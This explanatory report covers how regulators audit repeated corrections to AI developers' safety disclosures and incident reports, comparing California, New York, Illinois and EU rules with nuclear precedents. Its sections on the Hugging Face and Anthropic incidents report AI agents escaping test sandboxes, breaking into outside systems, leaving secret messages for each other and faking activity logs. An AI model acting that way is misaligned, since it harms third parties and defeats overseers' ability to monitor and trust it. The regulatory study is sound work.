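# How regulators audit successive corrections to safety disclosures and incident reports

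## Why repeated corrections must be read as one record

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models and report serious incidents to governments. They also revise what they have published, sometimes within hours and sometimes over months, so a regulator checking whether a company has been accurate and open has a series of versions to read. Regulators of nuclear plants, medicines, cars and company accounts have long dealt with similar series, and they developed most of the methods for reading them.

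California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year.

### The documents

One of the four most important kinds of document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the main ones. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, xAI the Risk Management Framework and Google the Frontier Safety Framework. Most set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and attach safeguards to each threshold.

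Developers publish a system card with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives results on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk of the model acting against its developer's intentions in high-stakes settings. SB 53 requires developers to publish a "transparency report" with each new model, and a system card can serve as that report. An edit to a system card that looks routine can therefore change a legally required disclosure.

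In a risk report, a developer periodically argues, with evidence, that its models pose a stated level of risk. An incident report describes one event. In California, an incident report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from the public records law, so the public may know about an incident only from a company blog post while the regulator holds a separate account. An auditor should include both accounts in the record and compare them.

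### How the documents change

The baseline filing is the first version of a safety disclosure or incident report. A correction is any later change to a factual claim in that filing, whatever the developer calls it, because developers' names for changes are a weak guide to what happened.

An update replaces text that may have been true when written, because something has since changed. OpenAI revised its framework this way in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer risk categories, while Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models (models given further training for a narrower purpose). Such a revision changes a promise rather than correcting a fact, but it must still go into the record, because readers cannot assess a later claim that the company "followed its framework" without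 knowing which version applied.

A supplement adds to an earlier document that stays in force. Anthropic's addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 relied on the full Claude 4 system card of May 2025, so a reader needs both.

"Clarification" is the least reliable label. In the changelog at the front of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had "incorrectly reported" training only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, when it had trained on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. The reported scores came from a different, semi-private set. The entry ends by saying that the matter has been clarified, but it is a correction, because it replaced a false statement with a true one. Anthropic made the correction openly, giving the old claim, the new claim and the date in one place.

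A retraction is a notice that an earlier report should not have been made or no longer stands. A silent edit is a change made without notice, so readers can detect it only if they kept a copy of the earlier version.

OpenAI, for example, published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, took it down for reasons it would not disclose, and put it back with different numbers. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reconstructed the changes from internet archive snapshots.

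| Figure in OpenAI's announcement | 2:23 p.m., 3 September | About 5:20 p.m., 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (its predecessor) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath score, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath score, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

In three of the four rows, the first and last figures are identical, so someone who compared only the launch version with the next day's version would conclude that those figures had never changed.

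OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model snapshot, test setup and run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimate. This is plausible, since an evaluation engineer at the AI company Snorkel AI told Forlini that such late shifts are common, and some of the edits raised the scores of Anthropic's models on a healthcare test. The engineer also wanted companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score, which OpenAI had not done. Most of the edited figures measure performance, not safety, but a developer could edit a safety figure on a web page in the same way, and outsiders could not prove it without saved copies of the page.

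### Speed against accuracy

Early reports are useful but incomplete, so a correction should not automatically count against the developer.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the models' hacking abilities. *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (Geo News, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders understand what had happened. OpenAI published its full report more than a month later. If it had waited until then to disclose anything, other firms would have had much less information in the meantime.

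The EU's AI Act lets a company file an initial, incomplete report of a serious incident, as Freshfields notes. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, goes further and calls for an initial report within days, intermediate reports while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report with an analysis of root causes. Signatories who lack a required piece of information must record that they lack it. This rule helps auditors tell whether a later version fills a gap or contradicts a confident statement, which is hard to do unless the developer marked the gap at the time.

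An honest developer working to a short deadline will usually have to revise its report, probably more than once. A single report that needs no corrections may have been filed late.

A developer that admits only what has already come out can leave a trail of corrections that looks, from outside, much like an honest developer's. Its first notice is short, its second concedes something a journalist or victim has since found, and its third is longer and worse. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach grew from a July post to a conference talk in early August to the full report. According to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the full report added that an internal team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. Either a slow, honest reconstruction of events or a decision to hold back the May observation could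 produce that order of disclosure, so the order alone cannot settle which it was. The worked audit of those statements returns to the evidence that might.

Punishing all revisions would make matters worse. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few of them serve both learning and accountability, since the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. A voluntary scheme meant for learning fails if people expect a fine for what they report. The same is probably true of corrections. A developer that expects a penalty for each one can easily avoid it by reporting later, or by wording the first notice so vaguely that nothing in it will ever need correcting.

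### The Fukushima severity ratings

Japan's nuclear regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), rated the March 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi four times in a month as it corrected its assessment. It used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), on which countries rate nuclear events from 0 to 7. The Japanese government (2011) explained each rating in its report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

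| Date in 2011 | Provisional level | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 3 | Loss of all power had left emergency core cooling unusable at Units 1 and 2 |
| 12 March | 4 | After venting and an explosion at Unit 1, NISA judged that over 0.1% of the radioactive material in the core had escaped |
| 18 March | 5 | Signs of fuel damage at Units 2 and 3; release put at several percent of the core's contents |
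| 12 April | 7 | Two estimates of the total release to the atmosphere, both far above the Level 7 threshold |

An account that begins at Level 4 misses the baseline filing, which was a 3.

The last step raised the rating to Level 7, which applies when the release is equivalent to more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131 (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second). METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), issued by NISA's parent ministry, gives the calculation. NISA estimated that 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137 were released. The scale counts each terabecquerel of caesium-137 as about forty of iodine-131, so the caesium added the equivalent of 240,000, for a total of 370,000. NISA based its estimate on an analysis of the state of the reactors. A second body,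 the Nuclear Safety Commission, worked backwards from radiation measured in the environment and reached 630,000. The estimates differ by a factor of 1.7, but both are high enough for Level 7.

Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributed the higher Fukushima rating to new data on the release, not to any change in conditions at the site. Part of the increase also came from a change in what NISA was rating. Units 1, 2 and 3 had each carried a separate Level 5 rating, and the new rating treated them as a single event, according to IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011). When a figure rises sharply, an auditor should check early whether it still measures the same thing.

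The record is good evidence that the ratings changed because knowledge grew. Each rating has a date and a stated technical basis, and two bodies using different methods agreed on the last one. NISA also labelled the ratings provisional, so nobody could fairly call the rating of 5 a false statement of its final view.

The series of Fukushima ratings is weaker evidence of promptness. The Japanese government conceded that the last rating, Level 7, should have come sooner. NISA's estimate was several times the Level 7 threshold, which suggests, but does not prove, that a much rougher calculation would have justified that rating before 12 April.

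The ratings are almost useless for judging candour, because the plant's operator was giving its own account of the same reactors. For two months the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) described their condition as "core damage". According to CTV News, company officials knew that meltdowns had occurred, and computer simulations also indicated this. Three lawyers appointed by the company to investigate found that its president at the time had told officials to avoid the word "meltdown", allegedly under pressure from the Prime Minister's Office. TEPCO (2016) accepted that finding and apologised, and the new president told reporters that he would call it a cover-up. All of this emerged five years after the accident. The phrase "core damage" was not false, so it would have passed any check that looked only for inaccurate statements.

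The ratings alone show that regulators steadily acknowledged bad news. Learning about the operator requires comparing its statements with the ratings, and then examining evidence from inside the company about what its people knew on each date.

Frequent revisions can also make an incident harder to understand. After a tank at the same site later leaked contaminated water, Japan asked whether to rate the leak. In its *Draft of points for answer to the Permanent Mission of Japan*, the IAEA advised settling on a defensible rating, since frequent changes would not help to convey the situation clearly. The agency handled this problem well in its 2011 log, where the entry for 12 April gives the new rating, lists the earlier ones beneath it and includes a warning that the Japanese authorities may revise it again.

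### What the latest version leaves out

An auditor has to judge conduct as well as establish what happened. When a report has been corrected many times, the last version is often the least informative about conduct, though it is presumably the most accurate and may be enough for a reader who only wants the facts of the incident.

People act on the version available at the time. Anyone who made a decision about Fukushima between 18 March and 12 April did so when the rating was Level 5, and whether the decision was sensible depends on that rating, not the later Level 7. A customer who read OpenAI's announcement on the evening of 3 September saw a hallucination rate of 2%, but by the following day the page no longer mentioned that figure.

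Small changes also accumulate, and they are easy to miss among trivial ones. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists standardised footnote capitals and a benchmark score lowered by a tenth of a point. Next to the score change is an edit to a safety commitment, from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic said it made the edit to match the wording of the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. Readers have to check that card to tell whether the edit corrected a misquotation or narrowed the commitment.

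Commitments can also shift between documents. Gallagher, who writes for a group that tracks such changes, argues that Anthropic met SB 53 with a new, thinner compliance document while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. In February 2026 the company removed that policy's core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. "Thinner" is a critic's judgement, but a reader who followed only the compliance document would have missed the removal.

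The order of publication also helps show who found an error. A correction is self-found if the developer discovered the error before any outsider raised it, and outsider-found if it followed a prompt from a regulator, journalist, victim or researcher. The final text can be identical in both cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered a web-browsing score from 74.72% to 74.01% because the company's improved detection of cheating had flagged nine more answers, and the dated entry states this reason. The entry on Opus 4.5's training data does not indicate who noticed the mistake. After the Hugging Face breach, the victim published on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July, but a reader who starts from the August report would miss that sequence.

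An auditor works through such a record in a fixed order, first establishing what the developer had to report and correct, and by when. The auditor then uses a claim register to trace each claim through every version. After that, the auditor judges which changes were material (capable of influencing a reasonable regulator's decision) and whether the developer earns credit for making them, and determines what the developer knew at each filing. The next step is to decide whether to order an independent review by people the developer does not control, and how to set one up. Finally, if the developer has a pending application that relies on the corrected data, the regulator must decide whether the application can proceed.

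## Working out what the developer had to report and correct

An error in a blog post and the same error in a statutory filing can have very different legal consequences. The auditor therefore starts by listing every statement in the record on its own line, with the duty that required it, the deadline, the event that triggered the deadline, any duty to update the statement, and the penalty if it was false or incomplete. The auditor also lists statements that no law required, writing "none" under duty, because some laws punish a false statement wherever the developer makes it.

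The relevant law is the one in force when the developer made the statement. Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers with mostly the same wording, but in 2026 only California's was in force. The European Union's requirements for developers of the most capable models have applied since August 2025.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. After a material modification, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. An auditor should record the dates the developer adopted and published each revision, because the public version may not be the one in use for up to 30 days.

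The 30-day rule applies only to the document that serves as the company's framework under the law. If Gallagher is right that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, the company could probably rewrite it without publishing a justification.

The statute requires transparency reports for new and substantially modified models, but it does not expressly require developers to correct a report if a mistake turns up later. A correction like Anthropic's to the Opus 4.5 system card would therefore be listed as voluntary.

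A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office can be very short. The state's form has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterwards "may file an amended report". Amending is optional, so a developer does not break the reporting rule merely by filing a thin first report and never adding to it.

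Large developers also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 has no general duty to correct. Its nearest substitute is a rule that bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The rule depends on what a statement is about, not where it appears, so on its face it covers a blog post as well as a filing.

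Much of what a safety document contains still falls outside the ban. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The hallucination rates that OpenAI changed and then changed back in September would be hard to fit under that definition.

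The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest belief with no basis is not enough. The exception should protect most honest first notices, but it gives much less protection to a developer that repeats a claim after its own staff have found the error. The statute does not settle whether leaving an old page online counts as making the statement again, so the auditor should note when the developer learned of the error and how long the page stayed up.

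Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report incidents but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 for ignoring it.

### New York and Illinois

New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state's official code gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

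The amended text in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* keeps California's 30-day rule, false-statement ban and good-faith exception. The main difference for an auditor is the deadline for reporting incidents. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred, or after learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has. Under California's wording, a developer could argue that it had discovered nothing reportable until its investigation ended. New York's wording rules out most of that argument, so an auditor may need two starting dates for the same event.

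New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. A developer that repeats one false claim in three successive filings faces a maximum of $1 million if the court treats them as a single violation and $7 million if it counts each filing.

The law allows daily fines for uncorrected errors in only one document, the disclosure statement that a large developer must file before it may build or operate a frontier model in the state. The state can fine the developer $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information in the statement. The statement must list company names, addresses, owners and contact people, so the daily fine could in principle apply to a wrong contact address, but not to an uncorrected incident report.

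The power to make rules is more promising. The new office that runs the scheme, inside the Department of Financial Services, may consider further reporting requirements, and the statute gives "post-critical safety incident information" as an example. The office could probably use this power to require follow-up reports without a new law. Until it does, amended reports are optional, as in California.

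Illinois SB 315, enacted as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also has a 72-hour deadline, the same scale of penalties and a similar disclosure statement. Developers report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the transparency and audit duties begin a year later.

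Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) ranks as the most significant difference between the laws. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe any material deviations from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

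These audits may be less useful for incident reports than they look. The auditor tests compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and false statements, whereas the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. An auditor could check for false incident reports under the ban on false statements, but a late or missing report seems to fall outside the required audit. The drafters may have intended the audits to cover incident reporting, because a separate provision on accepting federal rules in place of the state's describes them as if they did. The state is entitled only to the redacted audit report.

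### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. *Article 55* requires them to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days, but the code of practice that providers may rely on to demonstrate compliance does.

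The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the timetable in the Code of Practice. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates follow every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. Suppose a developer has 15 days to file the first report, resolves the incident on day 60 and uses all the time allowed. It files the first report on day 15, an update on day 43 and the final report on day 120. The record contains three versions even if nobody made a mistake, and under this timetable an auditor should worry more about a missing update than a changed one.

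Signatories to the code also agree to monitor press reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, so they will find it harder to claim they did not know about a problem that an outsider had already made public.

The code is optional, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and a company can show compliance in other ways. The auditor should check whether the developer signed it. If the developer did not, the test is "undue delay", and someone has to judge how much delay was reasonable.

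Signatories must also give the AI Office a Model Report before they place a model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The report covers the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced the model's systemic risks. The code provides for later updates to this report and for changelogs, so a European regulator should be able to see what changed without rebuilding the history from web archives. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used the code to write a template for safety frameworks. The template's last sections cover what triggers a reassessment, what the reassessment contains, and the changelog.

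The European Commission can demand documents and information, require a provider to take measures, and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider risks that fine if it refuses a request, or if it intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The word "incomplete" makes this stricter than the American bans, under which an omission is a violation only if it makes a statement misleading. An auditor should therefore mark which statements were answers to a formal request.

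These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face breach came on 21 July 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
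| First incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Code: deadline depends on severity |
| Later incident reports | Optional | Optional | Optional | Code: every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
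| Material change to framework | Publish with justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Code: update with changelog |
| False statements | Banned if material and about catastrophic risk or the framework; good-faith exception | Same | Same | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to requests |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
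| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Commission may evaluate the model |

American nuclear licensees have a standing duty to give their regulator complete and accurate information, but none of the three state laws places a similar duty on developers. All three let a developer satisfy the incident-reporting rules by complying with an equivalent federal rule, if the state designates one and the developer declares that it will use it. An auditor should check for such a declaration, since it would change the reporting deadline.

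### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable in California

California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the July 2026 intrusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

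All three states share a definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm: stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leading to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt in the intrusion, so only the fourth category could apply, which covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show materially increased catastrophic risk.

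Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the July facts against each element. They were unsure whether there was deception, because the models might just have used every available means to finish the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the models had hidden their efforts. They thought the evaluation exclusion probably did not cover the incident, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on a set task and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured. They concluded that it was far from clear whether the law applied.

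The public broadcaster KQED was more definite, reporting in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This reads the exclusion too broadly, because "this behavior" in the exclusion refers to deceiving the developer, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit that.

Snow also answered before METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation of the breach in late August. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is much closer to deceiving the developer's monitoring than anything publicly known in July, though the incident might still not meet the catastrophic-risk element.

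An auditor should therefore repeat the threshold test whenever a correction adds facts. If the new facts make an event reportable, the reporting deadline presumably runs from the day the developer learned them, which may be well before it published them. The auditor should also ask when the developer decided not to file, and for its written reasons. SB 53 doesn't require a company to write down such reasons, so they may not exist. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

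### Whether the EU Act reaches internal testing

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the same intrusion was reportable in Europe, although future incidents may not be. The dispute is over whether a model still being tested counts as on the market.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, written before the incident, takes the narrower view. The act regulates only models placed on the EU market, and two of its provisions exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On this reading, a company whose unreleased model escapes from a test has no duty under Article 55, however serious the consequences.

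The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports a wider view. It treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company cannot escape the act just by keeping its most powerful model for its own staff. The guidance still assumes that the model is part of a system in service, which a model in a test environment may not be.

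The wider view seems stronger for models in everyday internal use, and the narrower one for models that exist only in testing. OpenAI attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI can hardly rely on the research exclusion for that model's part in the attack. A breach by unreleased models alone would be much harder to bring under the act. The auditor should therefore establish whether each model was on the EU market on the date of the incident.

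OpenAI informed the AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch, but this does not settle whether the law required it to. A cautious company may report an event that it believes is exempt. It has little reason to fear doing so, because the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### Proposals to lower the threshold

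On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

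That definition fits the Hugging Face breach closely, but it may be too narrow. It would not obviously cover a model that escaped its test environment without reaching anyone else's systems. Critics also questioned OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra costs could protect established companies from smaller rivals, though he accepted that more capable models may need the protections.

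Arnold and Llerena would go further and base reporting on how much the government could learn about risk from an event. Unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capability, and safeguard failures would qualify, even if no one was harmed. If a fast report would interfere with containing the problem, the developer could file a simple notice first and a fuller account later. Their scheme would generate more corrections, but an auditor would have a dated baseline filing to compare them with.

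OpenAI made its request in the final days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether an amendment could pass in time. New York may be able to get more information after an incident more quickly through rulemaking, but the statute itself defines a critical safety incident.

### When the public and confidential accounts differ

A developer's confidential report and its public post about the same event can differ for innocent reasons. One may be based on three days of investigation and the other on three weeks. The company may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, add that public statements tend to be broader than filings. In their example, a transparency report describes incident reporting for one family of models, while the chief executive tells investors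 that incident reporting covers every system built on those models.

A gap between a company's public statements and the regulatory record can also be evidence of deception, as in their main case. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. The full account came out only after California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended the company's permit. Investors sued, and a federal court in Michigan compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record. In March 2025 the court allowed key claims to proceed, holding that the gaps were enough to allege falsity and intent. The court needed both records to reach this ruling, which was preliminary and not a finding of fraud.

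A developer's public account of an incident can be fuller than its confidential report. A California incident report need contain little more than a date, a reason and a short description, and OpenAI voluntarily published far more than that about the Hugging Face incident. An auditor who reads only the state's file could therefore miss details that are already public.

Getting both accounts takes planning, because California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California may share its reports with the Legislature, the Governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, so an auditor inside one of those bodies can ask for them. The same provision does not mention the quarterly summaries on internal use, which may be harder to obtain. An outside auditor will usually need the developer's cooperation, though Illinois will provide a right of access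 for its annual audits from 2028. If a publication is redacted, the auditor should ask for the original text, which all three laws require developers to keep for five years. Once New York's law takes effect, one event could produce a 72-hour report there and a 15-day report in California. Comparing the two would show what the developer added or changed in between.

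## Tracing each claim through every version

An auditor can compare two reports on one event by eye. When there are more versions, or several documents that change separately, the auditor needs a claim register, a table with one row for each factual claim, showing its wording in every version.

Anthropic's account of its own security incidents in the summer of 2026 is a good example because the company changed both its figures and its explanation, and mostly gave reasons. The baseline is *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic posted on 30 July. During hacking tests that Anthropic believed were offline, Claude models reached the open internet and broke into outside organisations' systems, in one case after publishing a harmful software package. Anthropic edited the post on 3 August, published a much longer assessment on 9 September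 and corrected that assessment the next day.

### Building the register

The auditor starts by collecting every version, including web pages, filings, press statements and any copies that archives or journalists saved. For each one, the auditor records the address, the developer's date, the time of capture and a hash of the file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, usually with a method called SHA-256, and changing even a comma in the file produces a different string. If the developer later hands over what it calls the original, the auditor can compare hashes in seconds to check whether it is the same file. A hash doesn't prove when the file existed, so the auditor should also send the hash to someone outside the case on the day of capture, or use a copy from an archive that neither side controls.

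The auditor next identifies the baseline filing, which may be a confidential report to a regulator that predates the public post. If nobody saved the first version, other people's quotations can partly replace it. On 30 July the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's sentence about finding three incidents in 141,006 test runs, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported matching figures. Anthropic's page still had the same numbers in September, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the company did not change them in between.

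The auditor then splits the text into single factual claims. Anthropic wrote in July that it had reviewed 141,006 runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access" and identified three incidents. This contains at least three claims:

- Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs.
- Those were the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.
- The review found three incidents.

By September the claims about the size of the review and its result were still true. The claim about which runs could reach the internet was wrong, because Anthropic had found more such runs. An auditor who had recorded the whole sentence as one claim would have had to mark all of it true or false.

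Splitting a long system card this finely would produce thousands of rows. It is more practical to start with claims that carry a legal duty and passages that a text-comparison program marks as changed. The program will miss a claim that the developer leaves unchanged in one document but contradicts in another, so someone still has to read each new document against the register.

| Column | What the auditor enters |
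|---|---|
| Claim number | A permanent number of the auditor's own, which survives any renaming by the developer |
| Claim | One factual statement in neutral words |
| Duty | The law or commitment that applied to the statement, or "none" |
| Unit | What a figure counts, and out of what total |
| Wording | The exact words in each version, with the version's date and hash, or "absent" |
| Evidence | What the developer relied on at the time, such as logs, an experiment or an estimate |
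| Certainty | Whether the developer marked the claim as preliminary or incomplete |
| Change | Gap filled, error corrected, claim narrowed, claim widened, claim withdrawn, or edited without notice |
| Finder | Who found the error, when, and what they were doing at the time |
| Reason given | The developer's stated reason, or "none" |
| Old text | Whether the earlier version is still online, and whether it carries a notice |

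The finder and reason columns are the hardest to fill in honestly. The auditor should enter only what a document supports and otherwise write "not stated", even when the answer seems obvious. Who found an error affects how much credit the developer gets for correcting it, and a guess in the register can easily be treated as a finding later.

### Nuclear event reports and their retractions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, includes several of these columns in its paperwork. A reactor operator telephones the NRC within one, four or eight hours of a reportable event, depending on its significance. In most cases the operator also sends a written "licensee event report" within 60 days of discovering the event. NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, last fully revised in January 2013, explains how to number, correct and withdraw these reports.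 NRC's *Event Reporting Guidelines* page lists two later supplements, from 2014 and 2024.

Each written report has a three-part number. For example, 1991-045-01 is the first revision of the report on the 45th event of 1991 at one reactor. The last part counts revisions, starting at 00 for the original, so anyone who holds a report ending in 02 knows that two earlier versions exist and can ask for them.

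An operator that finds its report incomplete, or finds a significant technical error, has to send a full replacement text and mark the changed passages with a vertical line in the margin. Readers then don't have to piece the account together from fragments. The line shows where the text changed but not what it used to say, so an auditor still needs the earlier version, which the new report replaces in the NRC's database.

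The form also has a box where operators can indicate that they plan a follow-up report and give an expected date. The date is only a target, but readers can see from it that the operator considers the account unfinished, and the regulator knows when to ask for the rest if it hasn't arrived. A frontier developer could add a similar line to an incident post with very little effort.

Operators may not use a revision to report a new event. The NRC found that some had added failures discovered months later to an old report because they were loosely related. A search by report number would then find one event where there were two.

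An operator that decides an event was not reportable can retract its telephone notification at any time by calling again and giving its reasons. The NRC keeps both the notification and the retraction in its database, so a later reader can see that the operator once thought the event serious enough to report and can judge its reasons for changing its mind.

The NRC handles written reports less well than telephone notifications. Operators cancel a written report by letter, and the NRC files the letter with the report but deletes the report from the searchable database. If an operator has assigned a number to an event that turns out not to be reportable, the NRC prefers that the operator reuse the number rather than leave a gap in the series. But a gap is useful to an auditor because it prompts someone to ask what was there. The way the NRC handles telephone notifications is the better model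 for AI incident reports.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

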